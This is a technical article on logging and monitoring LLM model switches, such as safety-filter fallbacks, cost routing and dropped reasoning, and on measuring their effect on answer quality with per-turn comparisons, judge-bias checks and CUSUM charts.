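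Sticky turns can distort this comparison. Suppose classifiers decline 100 requests in a day and a fallback model answers 90 of them, which leaves a gap of 10. If sticky routing sends another 30 turns straight to the fallback model, a program that counts `fallback_message` entries will find at least 120, which hides the gap. The entry also appears when every model in the chain has declined and the user received nothing. To get the right figure, the operator should count only replies that followed a refusal and did not end in one.

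The main agent's `fallbacks` setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so a subagent without its own setting can return a refusal even when Opus 4.8 would have answered the main agent's own call. One user request can then produce several refusals, and the log needs a row for each model call to show which agent received each refusal.

### How other software records a fallback

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, condenses Anthropic's response into a short record. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* lists what the record contains: the requested model, the fallback model, a count, the chain of handoffs and the raw list of attempts. Inspect then adds up the fallbacks for each test item. A sticky turn gets the same record with an empty chain, a difference that is easy to miss. For example, a sample program in Inspect's guide searches the logs for fallbacks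 and labels every one as a refusal by the requested model, which is wrong for sticky turns.

Anthropic's current documentation puts the refusal category in the `trigger` field when a fallback model answers, although according to the guide the API doesn't report it. Teams that use Inspect should check the raw response for the category. Inspect also ignores the fallback setting, with a warning, on Bedrock, Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, so the same test can produce an answer from Opus 4.8 on one platform and a refusal on another. A refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt at the task, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. A live monitor that scores refusals as bad answers has the same problem.

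OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents through its own gateway, records the OpenTelemetry standard's requested-model field for each model call and adds its own fields for the provider and the model. Another field shows whether the record covers a single request or a whole turn. An operator needs to check this field before relying on the model's name, because a turn can include several requests answered by different models.

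### Reasoning that doesn't cross the switch

Current Claude models can reason in private before they answer. The API returns this reasoning in *thinking blocks*, which contain an encrypted copy for the application to send back with the rest of the conversation. Each model can read only certain other models' blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that if a conversation switches to a model that can't read a block, the API leaves the block out of the request without an error or a charge, and the new model answers without that reasoning.

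The next table shows which switches keep earlier reasoning on Anthropic's own API as of early December 2026, based on Anthropic's published list.

| From | To Fable 5.2 | To Fable 5.1 | To Opus 5.5 | To Sonnet 5.5 | To Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | – | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Fable 5.1 | kept | – | lost | lost | lost |
| Opus 5.5 | kept | kept | – | lost | lost |
| Sonnet 5.5 | kept | lost | kept | – | lost |
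| Haiku 5.5 | kept | lost | kept | kept | – |

Among these models, the previous model's reasoning is always lost when a conversation moves to a weaker one. This happens when a cost router sends an easy question from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5. It also happens in every automatic safety fallback, because none of the permitted substitutes can read the reasoning of the model that declined. Anthropic's help-center article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists this restriction among the company's defenses against unauthorized distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the output of a stronger one.

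Missing reasoning may cause some switch effects. After a fallback, Opus 4.8 receives Fable 5.2's answers and tool results but not the reasoning behind them. In a no-switch baseline with thinking on, Opus 4.8 would have its own earlier reasoning. If it does worse after a switch than in the baseline, the cause could be Fable 5.2's text, the missing reasoning, or both. Anthropic warns that losing the reasoning can also make the first turn after a switch slower and more expensive, so a jump in cost on that turn is weak evidence that the answer got worse.

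On Anthropic's own API and one of the Google Cloud versions, developers can send the beta header `thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01` to get a field called `input_transformations`, which lists the blocks the API dropped and why. The reason `model_binding_mismatch` means the new model can't read the block, and `organization_binding_mismatch` means the block came from an unconnected account. Developers can complete the log's "history passed on" field by copying in the number of dropped blocks and the reasons.

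The API doesn't alter the application's stored conversation. When a session returns to Fable 5.2, the model can again read its own earlier reasoning and that of the model that filled in, but only if the application has kept the reasoning blocks. The application shouldn't delete these blocks at a switch or edit anything that comes before them. If it adds a sentence about the switch to the system prompt and later sends Fable 5.2 its old blocks, the request fails by default.

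### A five-turn session as log rows

Suppose a developer is working on login code with Fable 5.2, and the operator has named Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In turn 2, the developer asks how an attacker might get past the login page. A classifier declines the request, and Opus 4.8 answers. Turn 3 goes straight to Opus 4.8 through sticky routing. The developer then takes a two-hour break, during which the sticky routing expires. The API sends turn 4 to Fable 5.2 again, and the classifier lets the request through. The table leaves out the fields that stay the same.

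| Turn | Requested | Served | Reason | Previous author | Turns since switch | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | none |
| 2 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | safety filter (cyber) | Fable 5.2 | 1 | Fable 5.2's |
| 3 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | sticky routing | Opus 4.8 | 2 | Fable 5.2's |
| 4 | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | return to requested model | Opus 4.8 | 1 | none |
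| 5 | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | – | Fable 5.2 | 2 | none |

A log that recorded only the requested model would show five turns by Fable 5.2 and no switches. If Opus 4.8 misread the code in turn 2, the operator would blame Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 then relied on that mistake in turn 4, nobody reading the log could tell that the mistake came from another model.

Recording the served model corrects the authorship of turns 2 and 3 but doesn't reveal the second switch. In turn 4, Fable 5.2 is both the requested and the served model, and the response has no `fallback` block or `fallback_message` entry. The operator can detect the switch only by comparing the served model with the model that wrote the previous turn. A monitor that flags mismatches between requested and served models would flag turns 2 and 3, although no switch occurred at turn 3, and would miss turn 4, the first turn after the second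 switch.

### Privacy and retention

The minimal record contains no conversation text, so an operator can reasonably keep it longer than the transcripts and give more people access to it. It can still be sensitive, though. If the session ID can be traced to a named user, a row with the refusal category "bio" shows that a safety filter stopped that person's request on biology grounds, and the filter may well have been wrong.

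Recording the full text of messages needs tighter limits. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. OpenClaw records content only if the operator turns on content capture, and then limits and redacts what it records. Thinking blocks are harder to check because they can contain private information that a person reading the transcript can't see. Anthropic tells developers who remove a secret from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the secret first appears.

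Deletion dates also determine which conversations the operator can later use to test a new model. Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so a test team that replays old conversations through an unlinked account will lose the reasoning. Anthropic also requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2, so an operator who promises users faster deletion has to allow for the retained copy.

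## Why averages per model miss the effect

Once a log shows which model wrote each turn, the obvious way to summarize it is to score a sample of turns and average the scores by model. This *per-model average* covers all of a model's turns, whatever came before them. Claude Haiku 4.5's average, for example, includes both its replies in its own conversations and its replies after two turns by GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues call for monitoring "beyond per-model averages" but don't calculate how much such an average would miss, which is easy to do from their tables.

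### Dilution

Write s(A→B) for model B's mean score on turns that follow A's, and s(B→B) for its no-switch baseline. Suppose that a share p of B's turns come straight after a switch from A, and that B wrote the whole conversation in every other case. B's average is then

(1 − p) × s(B→B) + p × [s(B→B) + Δ(A→B)] = s(B→B) + p × Δ(A→B)

so the switches move it by pΔ. The largest loss on Multi-IF, the instruction-following benchmark, is the 7.6 points that Haiku loses after GPT-5-nano. If 2% of Haiku's turns follow such a switch, its average falls by 0.02 × 7.6 = 0.15 points, from 42.9% to 42.8%.

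How much traffic would it take to notice a fall that small? *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a formula for the number of test questions it takes to tell two models apart, and the formula works just as well for two periods on a dashboard:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (v₁ + v₂) / δ²

Here n is the number of turns in each period, δ is the difference to detect, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the scores. If the operator accepts a false alarm 5% of the time, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of catching a real change (80% *power*, in statistics), z₂ is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85. When a turn either passes or fails, the variance is the pass rate times the failure rate, which at a pass rate of 43% is 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245. The full formula also subtracts a term for questions that both sides answered, but two periods contain different conversations, so that term is zero. To see the fall in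 Haiku's average, the operator needs

n = 7.85 × (0.245 + 0.245) / 0.00152² ≈ 1.7 million turns per period.

The alternative is to compare Haiku's first post-switch turns directly with its other turns. The difference to detect is then the full 7.6 points. The post-switch turns pass 35.4% of the time, so their variance is 0.354 × 0.646 = 0.229, and

n = 7.85 × (0.245 + 0.229) / 0.076² ≈ 640 turns per group.

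The operator still has to wait for 640 post-switch turns to come in. At 2% of traffic that takes about 32,000 turns, roughly a fiftieth of 1.7 million. (Turns without a switch are plentiful, and with a very large comparison group about 310 post-switch turns would do.) The same calculation for other values of p, with Δ still at −7.6 points, gives:

| Share of turns that follow a switch | Fall in the average | Turns per period to see it in the average | Traffic that yields 640 post-switch turns |
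|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 points | 6.7 million | 64,000 |
| 2% | 0.15 points | 1.7 million | 32,000 |
| 5% | 0.38 points | 270,000 | 13,000 |
| 20% | 1.5 points | 17,000 | 3,200 |
| 50% | 3.8 points | 2,700 | 1,300 |

Dilution is mostly a problem when switches are rare. A cost router that changes the model on every other turn would visibly shift the average, while a safety filter that only occasionally triggers a switch would not.

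Companies that run A/B tests, which show a new feature to some users and compare them with the rest, have known for years that an average over all users can hide a feature's effect. Often only a few of the users in a test ever reach the page with the new feature. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule of thumb that if 5% of users reach it, analyzing only those users cuts the variance of the estimate about twentyfold. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018), based on work at LinkedIn, shows algebraically that including unaffected users always weakens the test. It also reports that about 10% of LinkedIn's analyses restricted to affected users used to be biased, in some cases because the feature changed which users counted as affected. An operator who compares post-switch turns with other turns runs a similar risk, since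 routers and safety filters don't select turns at random.

The figure of 1.7 million is optimistic because it assumes that every turn is independent and that users ask for the same things in both periods. In fact, turns from one session tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that even a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand items. A fall of 0.15 points is less than a tenth of that. An operator who detected it would still have to find out which of the month's many changes caused it.

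The calculation assumes that the switches started between the two periods. If 2% of Haiku's turns have followed GPT-5-nano's since the dashboard went live, the baseline already includes the 0.15-point drop, so the average never falls and more traffic doesn't help.

### Cancellation

A model can lose after one predecessor and gain after another. On Multi-IF, Gemini 3 Flash scores 6.1 points lower after GPT-5-mini's turns than after its own, and 2.5 points higher after Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If a share w of the switches into Gemini come from GPT-5-mini and the rest come from Sonnet, the mean effect is

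−6.1 × w + 2.5 × (1 − w)

which is zero when w = 2.5 / 8.6, or about 29%. Out of 1,000 switched conversations, GPT-5-mini would have started about 290, and these would contain about 18 more failures than if Gemini had written them from the start. The other 710 would contain about 18 fewer. Gemini's average would be the same as if switching did nothing.

Gemini's average is unchanged even when the operator counts only its first post-switch turns, which avoids dilution. The loss appears only when the operator splits those turns by prefix model.

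The 2.5-point gain in this example isn't statistically significant, so Sonnet's turns may not help Gemini 3 Flash, leaving nothing to offset the loss. The evidence is stronger on CoQA, the question-answering benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash loses 2.0 points after GPT-5-nano and gains 1.3 after Gemini 3 Flash, both significant at the 95% level. These effects cancel if about 39% of the switches come from GPT-5-nano and 61% from Gemini 3 Flash. But no other model has significant effects in both directions on the same benchmark, and with so many pairs tested, one of the two effects could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that cancellation happens in practice.

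Effects can partly cancel even without the unlucky mix of traffic needed for exact cancellation. With equal numbers of switches from GPT-5-mini and Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash's mean effect would be −1.8 points, which looks minor even though half the users would see a 6.1-point loss. The mean also changes with the mix of traffic. If a new routing rule raised GPT-5-mini's share from 29% to 60%, the mean effect would go from zero to −2.7 points, although neither pair of models behaved any differently. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might mistakenly look for a fault in Gemini.

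Khraishi and colleagues suggest their additive model as a compact alternative to tracking every pair. Its prefix and suffix numbers account for switching, but each is an average over many partners. For the two significant losses on Multi-IF, the additive model predicts only about 60% of the measured effect: 3.5 points instead of 6.1 for GPT-5-mini → Gemini 3 Flash, and 4.6 instead of 7.6 for GPT-5-nano → Haiku.

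### Forecasting a switch from two averages

Operators also use per-model averages to decide whether a switch is worth making. If B scores ten points higher than A, moving A's conversations to B looks like a ten-point improvement. But the users in those conversations get s(A→B), not s(B→B), so the change they experience is s(A→B) − s(A→A). Adding and subtracting s(B→B) gives

s(A→B) − s(A→A) = [s(B→B) − s(A→A)] + [s(A→B) − s(B→B)]

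The last bracket is the definition of the switch effect, so

s(A→B) − s(A→A) = [s(B→B) − s(A→A)] + Δ(A→B)

The remaining bracket is the forecast from the two averages, and Δ is exactly the amount by which that forecast is wrong. The table applies this to four switches on Multi-IF. (The last three columns come from whole conversations, so they can differ by 0.1 from what the rounded rates would give.)

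| Switch A→B | A alone | B alone | B after A | Forecast from averages | Switch effect | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.3% | 42.9% | 35.4% | +9.6 | −7.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | 43.4% | 50.0% | 43.9% | +6.6 | −6.1 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5-mini → GPT-5.2 | 43.4% | 47.5% | 42.9% | +4.0 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → GPT-5-nano | 46.5% | 33.3% | 46.5% | −13.1 | +13.1 | 0.0 |

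GPT-5-nano completed 66 of 198 conversations on its own and Haiku completed 85, so an operator comparing the averages would expect 19 more successes from switching to Haiku. When Haiku took over from GPT-5-nano mid-conversation, it completed 70, only four more than GPT-5-nano alone, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Nothing on a dashboard would look wrong, because quality didn't fall, but the operator would be paying for a better model and getting little of the benefit in conversations already under way.

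Few people would think to test an upgrade within one vendor's range, such as the move from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2. Going by the averages, the switch should have gained four points, but it lost half a point. The switch effect is not significant at the 95% level, so this row is weaker evidence than the two above it.

In the last row, the averages predict a 13-point loss, but there was none on the single turn that GPT-5-nano wrote. If it continued, it would have written more and more of the transcript, and its score might fall toward the 33.3% it gets alone. An operator who checked only that first turn could wrongly conclude that the cheap model was good enough for the rest of the session.

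Half of the 72 switches on Multi-IF are upgrades, meaning that the suffix model scores higher on its own than the prefix model. For these 36, the averages predicted a mean gain of 7.3 points, and the actual mean gain was 6.8. For the 36 downgrades, they predicted a mean loss of 7.3 points, but the actual loss was only 2.9. So the averages were about right for upgrades as a group, greatly overestimated the loss on the first turn after a downgrade, and were unreliable for any single pair. Operators deploy single pairs, which is a reason to measure the switch itself. Research on routers has started to do this too. *Handoff Curves* (2026) measures task success and cost on three benchmarks at each step where one model could hand over to another.

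### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

No company seems to have published an account of a switch effect that its dashboards missed. The closest case is an incident at Anthropic in which the servers were at fault and the model stayed the same.

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix to every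 platform two weeks later.

Anthropic gives no figure for how much worse the misrouted replies were. If they had succeeded ten percentage points less often, Sonnet 4's overall success rate would have dropped by 0.08 points in early August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. For more than three weeks, the average over all requests would have barely changed.

A fault in 0.8% of requests could reach 30% of users even without the later surge, because coding agents make many requests. Somebody who makes 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, has a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. The chances weren't independent, though, because the routing was sticky and follow-ups tended to go to the same wrong server. An average over requests is the same whether eight bad replies in a thousand go to eight different people or to one person in a row.

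Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem partly because, according to its postmortem, Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so it can still score well on tests that grade the finished task. Users stuck on a bad server faced more than isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the bad replies hard to find and reproduce.

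Two other bugs overlapped with the routing fault. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could make the system discard the most likely next word. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, so some customers were complaining while others saw nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. It then promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems.

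A log of requested and served models would not have caught the routing fault, because it would have shown Sonnet 4 as both. Engineers needed to compare replies by server type. When a switch is recorded, the operator already knows where to divide the data, which makes monitoring easier.

Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes: a lower default effort level, a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. Each affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and together they looked like a vague general decline. The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and in those it continued until the session ended. Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce any of the problems at first. Weeks of testing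 had also found no problem with the brevity instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. Again, the models hadn't changed, and an overall score didn't separate out the conversations where the harm was concentrated.

### What averages are still good for

A per-model average works well for faults that affect every turn. If a botched system prompt lowers Haiku's score by 7.6 points on every turn, p is 100%, and about 640 turns before the change and 640 after are enough to detect it. An operator who replaced the averages with post-switch monitoring would lose the simplest way to detect these faults.

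Averages are also the right basis for choosing which model should start new conversations, as long as they exclude sessions with a switch. On Multi-IF, Haiku scores 42.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 scores 39.9% when each works alone. Suppose an operator uses Haiku mainly as a backup for GPT-5-nano, so that half of Haiku's scored turns are the first after a switch. With a 7.6-point drop on those turns, Haiku's average would be 42.9 − 0.5 × 7.6 = 39.1%, and DeepSeek would appear to be the better model. The operator might then give new conversations to DeepSeek, even though Haiku's average fell only because it was continuing transcripts that GPT-5-nano wrote.

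pΔ fairly measures the effect of switches on the service as a whole. The best way to estimate it is to measure the effect on the affected cases and multiply by their share of the total, as Deng and colleagues describe for A/B tests. With p at 2% and Δ at −7.6 points, a million turns contain about 1,500 extra failures. Although an operator might reasonably decide that other problems matter more, these failures all fall within 20,000 post-switch turns. If a safety filter causes the switches, many of those turns may belong to the same few customers, such as a chemistry company whose ordinary questions keep triggering the filter.

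## Monitoring the first turn after a recorded switch

When the first turn after each switch is marked in the log, an operator can check whether switching makes the next answer worse and whether the harm has grown since last month. To measure the harm, the operator needs to compare these turns with turns that had no switch. A month-to-month chart isn't enough, because it stays flat if Claude Haiku 4.5 has always lost 7.6 points after GPT-5-nano's turns. Detecting a change in the harm requires comparing the same pair of models with its own past results. If the loss began on Tuesday, when somebody edited the system prompt, an average over the whole year would hardly move.

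### Lining sessions up on the switch

One session may switch at turn 3 and another at turn 40, so a plot of quality against turn number spreads the effect of the switch over many turns. To avoid this, the operator can renumber each session's turns so that the prefix model's last turn is −1 and the suffix model's first turn is +1, then average the scores at each position over many sessions. Economists call this an event study. A switch effect appears as a step between −1 and +1, while a slope that started earlier has some other cause.

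A single session can't show the step. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran drift detectors on individual 100-turn conversations and found that the detectors had a realistic chance of catching only very large drops.

The same experiments show why the plot needs a second line. The models kept track of something that changed every turn, such as a warehouse's stock, and each turn had one exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, an average of 2.5 points per turn, although the models had the full history in context and the questions got no harder. At that rate, accuracy would be 7.5 points lower in the three turns after a switch than in the three turns before it, even if the switch had no effect. That is almost exactly Haiku's loss after GPT-5-nano. Şenol used older or smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B)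 and calibrated the task to be hard for each, so current models probably decline more slowly on ordinary work. Still, the second line should show unswitched sessions at the same depth. If a session switched at turn 9, it should be compared with sessions that reached turn 9 without a switch, with their turn 9 also counted as +1.

In a session with several switches, turn +4 after one switch may be turn +1 after the next. The simplest rule is to stop counting turns from one switch when the next occurs. The plot can show a false recovery if users who get a bad answer at +1 tend to close the window, because the sessions still running at +3 are then mostly the ones that went well. The score at +1 should therefore include every switched session, even those that ended there.

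### Choosing a comparison

An operator has at least four things to compare a first post-switch turn with, and they don't all estimate the same quantity.

| Comparison | What the difference estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix model at the same depth in sessions it wrote alone | Δ(A→B), the switch effect | Switched conversations may be harder or easier than the others |
| Prefix model's turn just before the switch | The change the user sees from one turn to the next | Mixes in different models, questions and depths |
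| Random hold-out: sessions due to switch that stay on the prefix model | s(A→B) − s(A→A), the effect of the decision to switch | Impossible when the prefix model can't answer |
| Shadow answer: the prefix model also answers the first post-switch turn, but the user never sees it | The same difference, for that turn only | No user reacts to the hidden answer |

Comparing the first turn after a switch with the turn just before it is easiest, but also most misleading, because of regression to the mean. Suppose every turn has an 80% chance of success, whichever model writes it, and a router switches models whenever a turn fails. The turns just before a switch then have a success rate of 0% and the turns just after have a success rate of 80%, so switching appears to raise the success rate by 80 percentage points even though it has no effect.

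A hold-out avoids this because chance decides which sessions switch. The operator keeps the prefix model in place for a random tenth of the sessions that the router would move, then compares their results with those of the sessions that switch. This shows whether to switch, but it doesn't give Δ. For the switch from GPT-5-nano to Haiku on Multi-IF, a hold-out would show the 2.0-point gain but not the 7.6-point loss that Δ measures. To get Δ, the operator would have to subtract from the hold-out result the gap between the two models working alone, measured on the same kind of conversation.

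An operator can't hold out a session when a safety filter has declined the request or the prefix model is down. If two substitutes are allowed, the operator can choose between them at random and at least learn which one handles the flagged requests better.

Shadow answers give the most precise comparison because both models answer the same message after the same history. If 2% of turns follow a switch, the extra answers add about 2% to the number of model calls. For agents, the application must not run any tool the shadow answer calls, since doing so could send a second email or delete a file, so the comparison ends after one step. Like a hold-out, a shadow answer requires the prefix model to still be available.

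Only the comparison with unswitched sessions estimates Δ directly from live traffic. It is also the only one of the four that works for every cause of a switch. Its weakness is that nobody assigned conversations to the two groups at random.

### Why switched conversations are different

*The Handoff Tax*, the study of coding agents, incidentally shows how large this problem can get. The study switched models after a fixed number of steps, so any run that finished earlier was left out of the comparison. Haiku 4.5, working alone, passed 60.7% of the tasks on which Haiku was still running at the switch point, and 54.6% of those on which the stronger Opus 4.7 was still running. Among the Opus tasks, Haiku alone passed 62.5% of those that reached an early switch and 48.6% of those that reached a late one. Haiku started from scratch in all of these runs, so the 14-point range comes entirely from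 which tasks lasted long enough to be counted.

A careless comparison could easily hide an effect of that size. When Haiku took over from Opus at a late switch, it passed 63.1% of tasks, 14.5 points more than the 48.6% it scored on the same tasks by itself. Compared with the 62.5% from the early group, the gain would be only 0.6 points. The researchers avoided this mistake by scoring every baseline on exactly the tasks that had switched. These results are for finished tasks rather than first turns, but a monitor that pools switched turns from all depths has the same problem.

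In that study nobody chose which tasks to switch. Live systems do choose, and the direction of the bias depends on the cause:

- Escalation rules move tasks that are going badly, so the stronger model inherits the hard ones and the switch looks harmful.
- Cost routers move easy questions to cheaper models, so the switch looks harmless or even helpful.
- Safety filters pick out security, chemistry and biology. The substitute may do worse on those subjects anyway, and may refuse more often because of what the user asked.
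- Users who change models by hand are often unhappy already.

Of the causes of a switch, outages come closest to random assignment, because an outage affects whoever is mid-conversation, regardless of topic. Outage switches may still be more common during busy hours and in long sessions, so the comparison sessions should come from the same hours and depths. An operator with enough outage switches for a given pair of models can use their effect to check estimates from the other causes.

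Scores from before the switch provide another check. At turns −3 and −2 the prefix model is still writing in both groups, so switched sessions should score the same as unswitched sessions at the same depth. If they already score five points lower, something other than the switch separates the groups. Matching on task type, language, customer and requested model should narrow the difference. If it doesn't, a five-point gap at +1 is not evidence that the switch lowered scores. When a safety filter causes the switch, equal scores beforehand don't show that the switch caused a later gap, because the conversation may be ordinary until the message that triggers the filter.

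A change to a filter can provide a better comparison than matching. When Anthropic cut biology fallbacks in August 2026, many requests that would have switched in July stayed on Fable 5. An operator whose customers work in biology could compare similar biology requests from the two months. The difference would estimate the effect of being moved to another model, but it would also include the effects of anything else that changed in August. Nobody seems to have published a study of selection in safety fallbacks, or of hold-outs and shadow answers at a switch, so operators have no outside estimates to use.

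### What to measure on the turn

The signals below are roughly in order of how directly they measure quality.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Task check, such as whether the code passes its tests | A wrong or unfinished result | Harder tasks |
| Format validity | Missing fields, ignored length limits | New formatting requests |
| Tool errors | Wrong tool names or arguments | Faults in the tool |
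| User correction in the next message | A misread request | Whether users stay, and whether they saw a notice about the switch |
| Refusals | A model that won't continue the work | The subject of the conversation |
| Reply length | A copied or abandoned style | The suffix model's usual length |
| Latency and cost | Retries, extra reasoning | Lost caches and dropped reasoning blocks |

Task and format checks are the best basis for an alarm because a program can apply them identically to both groups. A user's correction may be about an error the prefix model made five turns earlier, so someone has to read a sample of corrections. Length, latency and cost almost always jump when the model changes, so they are informative only when compared with the suffix model's normal values at the same depth. Even then, an unusual value is a reason to read transcripts, not proof that answers got worse.

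Measures of whether answers look sound can miss failures, so they don't replace task checks. Şenol tested three such measures: whether repeated answers to the same question agree, whether reasoning steps contradict each other, and whether repeated answers use similar wording. As accuracy collapsed in the long conversations, agreement and coherence fell far less, and similarity of wording rose. The two measures that need repeated answers were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. In a separate test on 48 math problems, none of the three had a detectable link with failure. A model that has the wrong stock count will report it fluently every time, and a suffix model that relies on an inherited mistake could do the same.

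In that test, Mistral-7B solved 35% of the problems when its own earlier replies were left out of the context and 6% when they stayed in. With them in, it tended to say at the last turn that it still needed more information, although the user had supplied everything. Replies that ask for more information instead of answering are worth counting, because counting them takes little effort and any check for coherence would miss this failure.

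### When another model does the scoring

Open-ended replies can't be scored with a pass/fail test, so many teams ask a language model to judge them. The judge may favor models from its own family, which matters a great deal when the switch is between vendors.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare pairs of answers, for a total of 9,312 judgments. To separate favoritism from answer quality, the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an overall figure of 6.7. Checking only whether each judge preferred its own family's answers to the others' made Qwen appear biased by 16 points and Yi not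 at all, but that measure doesn't account for quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest.

Other results mostly agree. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to other models in their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on Qwen than the other judges were. Because the bias differs between judges, an operator can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

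The effect of a judge's bias toward its own model family depends on which replies are compared. Scoring a reply against a shadow answer compares two different models, so if a Claude judge scores Claude's reply against Gemini's, the bias directly affects the result. When the operator compares Haiku's replies after a switch with those from its own sessions, both sets come from Haiku, so most of the bias should cancel, though some may remain. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and that adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61% in their statistical model. If Haiku picks up GPT-5-nano's phrasing after a switch, a Claude judge might score the reply lower just because the phrasing is less familiar.

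The safest judge is a model from a family that produced neither the turns before the switch nor those after it. If it compares answers in pairs, it should judge each pair in both orders, because 55.4% of verdicts in Awuni's panel flipped when the order was reversed. People should also score a sample of the same turns.

### Tracking one pair over time

To learn whether a pair has got worse, the operator takes its first post-switch turns in date order and accumulates the evidence. The standard tool is the cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. Suppose Haiku's first turns after GPT-5-nano have succeeded 43% of the time, and the operator wants an alarm if the rate falls to 35.4%. Each result gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the lower rate:

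success: ln(0.354 / 0.43) = −0.194

failure: ln(0.646 / 0.57) = +0.125

The operator keeps a running total of the scores, starting at zero, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, say 5. The results success, failure, failure, success, failure give totals of 0, 0.125, 0.250, 0.056 and 0.181. Reaching 5 from zero would take 40 failures in a row, or a much longer series with somewhat too many failures.

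The floor at zero stops a run of good results from hiding a later run of bad ones. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, compared CUSUM with an older chart that has no floor and so lets a surgeon with a good record build up credit. They simulated a surgeon whose patients die 10% of the time, then added six deaths in a row starting with patient 94. By patient 100, every CUSUM was over its limit, compared with 32% of the older charts.

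At a success rate of 43%, the score averages −0.0123 per turn, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 35.4%, it averages +0.0120, so the total climbs. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives this change of sign as a general property of such scores. Dividing the threshold by the average increase per turn gives 5 / 0.0120, or about 415 switched turns until the alarm. This large-threshold formula, from *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), slightly overestimates the wait here because it ignores the floor at zero, which cancels some of the early decreases. With the floor included, the average wait is closer to 350 turns.

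The threshold also determines how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed. These are approximate averages:

| Threshold | Switched turns from the fall to the alarm | Switched turns between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 260 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 350 | 13,000 |
| 6 | 430 | 36,000 |

Raising the threshold by one unit adds about 83 turns of delay and makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. For a pair with 50 switches a day, a threshold of 5 seems a reasonable place to start, with a week's delay and a false alarm roughly every 260 days. A program can check the figures for any other setting by simulating a few thousand unchanged streams and recording how long each takes to trigger an alarm.

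The wait is long because one pass or fail is weak evidence of whether the rate is 43% or 35%. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes a detector that uses 33 features of each token and gets about 3.5 units of evidence per token on the same logarithmic scale, nearly 300 times the 0.012 from one pass or fail here. A graded score, such as the share of instructions a reply satisfies, may therefore give an earlier alarm than a strict pass or fail.

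Smaller falls take much longer to detect. If the true rate drops to 40%, the average score is still slightly negative, and the alarm takes around 1,700 turns to trigger. An operator who wants to detect three-point losses can compute the scores for a loss of that size, but must accept more false alarms or a longer wait.

### Keeping the baseline honest

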